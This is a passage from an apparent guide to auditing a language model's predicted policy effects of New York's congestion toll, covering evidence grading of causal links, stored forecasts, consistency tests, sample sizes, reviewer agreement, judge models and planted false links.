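Simeonova and colleagues found that acute asthma visits among young children in central Stockholm fell by 16 percent during the congestion tax trial and by about 50 percent after the tax became permanent. They aren't sure that cleaner air caused the whole decline, since children may also have walked more, played outside more or lived with less stress. They also studied only children whose mothers were born in Sweden, which makes it harder to apply the result to New York.

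They cite better evidence that cleaner air leads to fewer asthma visits, such as research on the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, when changes in travel affected both air quality and childhood asthma. In New York, *Changes in respiratory and cardiovascular morbidity air pollution risk and attributable burden* (2026) reports substantial falls in the illness attributed to fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, but it covers heart and lung disease in general. Evidence from elsewhere therefore supports the link, but it lends little support to this chain because the toll barely changed air quality.

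#### Shops and roads outside the zone

The evidence on shops depends on which places Manhattan is compared with. Joseph and colleagues first used mobile phone data to compare it with places 5 to 15 kilometres away. Visits to Manhattan appeared to fall by 6.5 percent, and spending also appeared to fall. But half of the people who commute to the zone live more than 13 kilometres from their jobs, so many live in or near the comparison area. If 100 shopping trips move from Manhattan to Brooklyn, the difference between Manhattan and the comparison area changes by 200, because Manhattan loses 100 trips and the comparison area gains 100.

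The researchers then chose comparison areas whose residents' daily movements had little connection with the zone. With this comparison, the changes in total visits and total spending were no longer significant, but visits to shops fell by 8.5 percent and visits to grocery stores by 7.9 percent. Their treated area extends north to 80th Street, so these figures don't describe the zone alone. Cook and colleagues, who compared New York with other cities, found little effect on spending.

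Fewer shopping trips don't necessarily mean lower sales, because people may buy more on each trip. "Shops lose sales" is therefore only plausible. If the model had written "fewer people visit shops", one study would have supported the link.

Cook and colleagues' findings contradict the prediction of slower traffic outside the zone. Speeds there rose, especially on roads that drivers often use to reach the zone. Prajapati reports 25 percent more vehicles on some East River bridges, which suggests that drivers changed their routes. But the MTA found that morning speeds on the crossings into the zone rose by 23 percent, so even if Prajapati's estimate is right, the extra vehicles don't seem to have caused longer queues there.

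| Link | Model's label | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Toll → vehicles entering the zone | Decrease | Supported here |
| Fewer vehicles → traffic speed in the zone | Increase | Supported here |
| Toll → bus and subway passengers | Increase | Supported here |
| Toll → money for public transport | Increase | Supported here |
| Fewer fine particles → asthma visits | Decrease | Supported elsewhere |
| More passengers → bus crowding | Increase | Only plausible |
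| More money → bus frequency | Increase | Only plausible |
| Toll → shop sales in the zone | Decrease | Only plausible |
| Fewer vehicles → fine particles | Decrease | Contradicted |
| Toll → traffic speed outside the zone | Decrease | Contradicted |

Evidence from New York supports four of the ten links, so link precision is 0.40. If the link supported by evidence from elsewhere and the three plausible links were also true, precision would be 0.80. The model's flag for traffic speed outside the zone counts as an error here because the direction is wrong, although it counted as correct earlier because the toll does affect that indicator.

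### Check the signs against opposing paths

The auditor now looks for paths that push an indicator in the other direction. Faster streets might attract more taxis, for example, which would offset some of the fall in private cars. The MTA found that taxi and ride-hailing trips in the zone rose by only 1.4 percent, so the label for vehicles stays at "decrease".

Bus crowding is harder to check. The MTA reports that bus routes serving the zone carry 8 percent more passengers and that buses in the zone are 2.3 percent faster. Faster buses can make more trips in a day, so if the same buses make 2.3 percent more trips, the number of passengers per trip rises by 1.08/1.023 − 1, or 5.6 percent. With Li and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 percent more passengers, it rises by 4.0 percent. The MTA would have to add about 4 to 6 percent more trips on top of those to cancel the increase.

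The toll brought in $468 million after costs by the end of October 2025, but the MTA plans to spend the money on projects such as subway signals, station access and electric buses, which replace diesel buses rather than add to the fleet. The revenue may therefore do little to reduce crowding in New York, at least for now, so "increase" is a reasonable label. The grade remains "only plausible" because the ridership figures count passengers and don't measure how full the buses are.

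### Store forecasts for the effects still to come

Some links concern effects that nobody can check yet. For these, the auditor asks the model for a probability and stores it with a date, an indicator and a method of comparison.

| Forecast, stored in December 2026 | Probability | Check in |
|---|---|---|
| In autumn 2027, the number of scheduled bus trips on routes serving the zone has grown at least 2 percent more since autumn 2026 than on other routes | 30% | January 2028 |
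| In 2027, passengers per bus trip on those routes are at least 2 percent above an estimate for a city without the toll | 55% | Early 2028 |
| In 2029, asthma visits by young children living in the zone are at least 5 percent below an estimate based on similar neighbourhoods | 15% | 2030 |

January 2028 is a convenient date because the MTA must publish an evaluation every two years after the first one. The auditor should also save the data needed for the comparison. During the toll's first year, the MTA's website compared daily entries with a seasonally adjusted baseline from October 2023. According to the TRB presentation, the MTA no longer maintains this comparison, so a forecast that relied on it would now be hard to score.

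### Tests that need no answer key

An auditor can also change the policy in the prompt and see whether the answers change sensibly. This takes minutes and works even for effects decades ahead.

The first change is to reverse the policy and ask what would happen if New York abolished the toll. Most signs should flip, but not necessarily all, because people don't always return to their old habits. When Stockholm's trial ended, pollution rebounded only somewhat, according to SNS. Still, if the model predicts more crowded buses both from the toll and from its abolition, at least one of the answers needs an explanation. In the illustration, eight of the ten labels flip.

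The auditor next tests the model with an irrelevant policy, such as a new colour for library cards. The auditor gives the model the full list of 12 indicators, its own ten and the two it missed, and asks which of them the policy would change. A model that flags six tends to flag indicators regardless of the policy. A harder test uses a policy that shares the real policy's vocabulary but not its substance, such as repainting the toll cameras. In this test, the model flags only traffic speed, presumably because workers would have to close a lane.

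Finally, the auditor rewords the policy, calling it a "congestion relief charge" in one version and a "driving tax" in another. The facts are the same, so the labels should be nearly the same. Some labels change by chance, so the auditor also has to run the original prompt twice. If one label in ten changes between the identical runs and one in ten changes after rewording, there is no sign that the wording matters.

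#### What consistency says about accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied tests of this kind for forecasts stated as probabilities. They wrote ten rules that follow from logic. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. For conditional forecasts, the rule is

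P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent chance to traffic falling, and a 60 percent chance to buses getting more crowded if traffic falls. To be consistent, it must assign a 54 percent chance to both happening.

The researchers measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a gambler could make by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites on more than half of the questions, and did about as badly when the researchers reworded a question.

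They then compared consistency with accuracy, using events whose outcomes they knew. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's consistency violations and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
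| Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional forecasts multiply | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional rule was a good guide to accuracy on both sets. It is also the rule closest to a consequence chain, where each effect depends on the one before, so an auditor who has probabilities for the links should use it. The rules about opposites and rewording most resemble the tests of reversed and reworded policies, but on the news questions they were little or no guide to accuracy. Reversing a policy is also not a strict test of logic, because the opposite of "the toll cleans the air" is "the toll doesn't clean the air", not "abolishing the toll makes the air dirtier". The study covered few models, all now old, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation between the two.

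A chain can pass these tests and still be false. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question obeys several of the rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. A model that wrongly applied Stockholm's air quality results to New York would predict cleaner air with the toll and dirtier air without it, under every wording, and would flag nothing for the library cards. Failing a test is more informative, because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

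### How many links to check

With ten links, the auditor can check them all. A graph with hundreds of links needs a random sample. To estimate precision p to within a margin of m, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

links. The result is largest when p is 0.5, which is the safe assumption before the audit. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96, and for a margin of 5 points it is about 385. Halving the margin takes four times the work. A single graph with only 340 links needs fewer, about 75 for a margin of 10 points, because the sample covers a good part of the graph.

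The formula assumes that the auditor draws the links at random. Checking the first 96 would mostly test the direct effects, which are usually the easiest to get right. To estimate a model's precision across policies in general, the auditor also has to allow for mistakes that links in the same chain share. With ten links per policy and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many links, or about 270 from 27 policies.

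*Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) tested nine programs that classify summaries of policy evaluations. The program that rates how well an evaluation attributes results to the policy got 80.4 percent of 102 test items right, with a wide confidence interval of 71.6 to 86.9 percent. The text of the brief gives a mean accuracy of 90 percent for the nine programs, but the nine figures in its table average 85 percent. An auditor should recalculate such averages whenever the individual figures are available.

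### Check the reviewers

Two reviewers should grade each link separately before they discuss it. In the illustration, they agree on eight of the ten grades and disagree about fine particles and shop sales. Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers decide whether to keep or drop each of 100 links. Both keep 60, both drop 15, and they disagree on 25, with one reviewer keeping 75 links in total and the other 70. They agree 75 percent of the time, but reviewers who kept that many links at random would agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, the form of kappa for two reviewers, is

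(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.38

The students who judged climate chains in the study by Allein and colleagues agreed even less. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) describe two cases from their own work, one on coding texts and one on summarizing policies, in which human evaluators could disagree. They also warn that a high-scoring output may not reflect the reasoning the task requires. Two reviewers can reach the same grade through discussion, but the auditor should keep their first grades because they show how much the result depends on who did the grading.

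#### A language model as judge

A judge model can read hundreds of links in the time a person needs for one and flag those that deserve a closer look. But it may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the chain, in which case its approval adds no evidence that a link is correct. The safest use is to give it a source and ask whether the source supports the link.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a model this way to build a benchmark from 744 published policy studies. The model checked whether each summary of a study's design followed from the text, and every summary that scored below 0.9 went to a person. Four people with graduate training in economics and public policy also reviewed every case.

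Judging a study's method may be harder. On the finished benchmark, models had to design a study for a given policy. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, chose the published study's statistical model only 49.3 percent of the time. Some of the alternatives it chose may have been reasonable, and stronger models have since appeared. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a judge model would notice the problem with the ring of comparison areas around Manhattan.

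An auditor can correct a judge's score by having people check a sample of the same links. Suppose the judge approves 80 of 100 links. In the sample, it approved 95 percent of the true links and 50 percent of the false ones. If p is the real share of true links, then

0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.80, so p = 0.67

The judge's score of 0.80 hid 13 points of error, because it approved half of the false links.

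#### Planted false links

The auditor can test whether reviewers notice errors by mixing in links known to be false. The best ones resemble the mistakes that models make. One might present Stockholm's fall in pollution as New York's, another might reverse the direction of an effect, and a third might cite a real paper that doesn't support the link. In the illustration, the reviewers catch four of the five false links.

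Five planted false links are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, but estimating a detection rate takes more. Suppose an auditor mixes 20 false links with 100 real ones from a model. The reviewers catch 16 of the 20, or 80 percent, and correctly reject 24 of the model's links. If they are equally good at spotting planted and real errors, the model's links contain 24/0.8, or 30 errors, so the reviewers missed six. With only 20 planted links, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, which puts the number of errors in the model's links between 26 and 41.

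Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case more than six got through. And a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20, so the auditor should plant some true links too. The auditor removes all the planted links before anyone uses the chain.

### What governments and analysts do now

Official guidance, such as the UK government's evaluation manual, describes what these tools could do better than it records what officials do with them.

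It is easier to find documented cases of analysts using language models to read about policies than to predict their effects. Dzebo and Kappe, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, used a language model to extract 81,758 summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits in 116 countries. The extraction method agreed with human coding about 85 percent of the time. They then used smaller programs to classify the summaries, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A database like this could help an auditor find what similar policies did elsewhere.

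Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) offer guidance for policymakers in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The three work at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, so their principles don't bind any government.

Control means choosing the model and the data deliberately and staying able to do the work without the model, which the experts practise when they write their own list first. Rigour means treating every output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness requires looking for the people the model has left out, who in the New York chain are the visitors from poorer neighbourhoods. Transparency means disclosing how officials used the model,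 in more detail when it supplied substance, such as a consequence chain, than when it only improved the wording.

The principles don't specify how many links to check or how many errors are too many. An official could check three links out of 300 and call the audit rigorous. A published form with both numbers filled in makes that harder.

| Item | Entry for the New York illustration |
|---|---|
| Question | Effects of the toll compared with no toll; changes below 2 percent don't count |
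| Model and output | Name, version, date, settings, prompt and documents; first answer, saved unchanged |
| Person responsible | A named official |
| Experts' list | Eight indicators, written before the experts saw the chain |
| Coverage and discovery rate | 1.0 and 0.67 |
| Precision of flags | 0.60 to 0.80, with two flags unjudged |
| Effects missed | Ambulance travel times; visits from poorer neighbourhoods |
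| Links checked | All ten |
| Grades | Four supported here, one supported elsewhere, three only plausible, two contradicted |
| Labels corrected | Traffic speed outside the zone, to "increase"; fine particles, to "no effect" (disputed) |
| Reversed policy | Eight of ten labels flipped |
| Irrelevant policy | One of 12 indicators flagged |
| Reworded policy | One of ten labels changed, the same as in a plain rerun |
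| Reviewers | Two people, no judge model; agreed on eight of ten grades; caught four of five planted links |
| Forecasts stored | Three, for checking between 2028 and 2030 |
| Date of the evidence | December 2026; next review in January 2028 |
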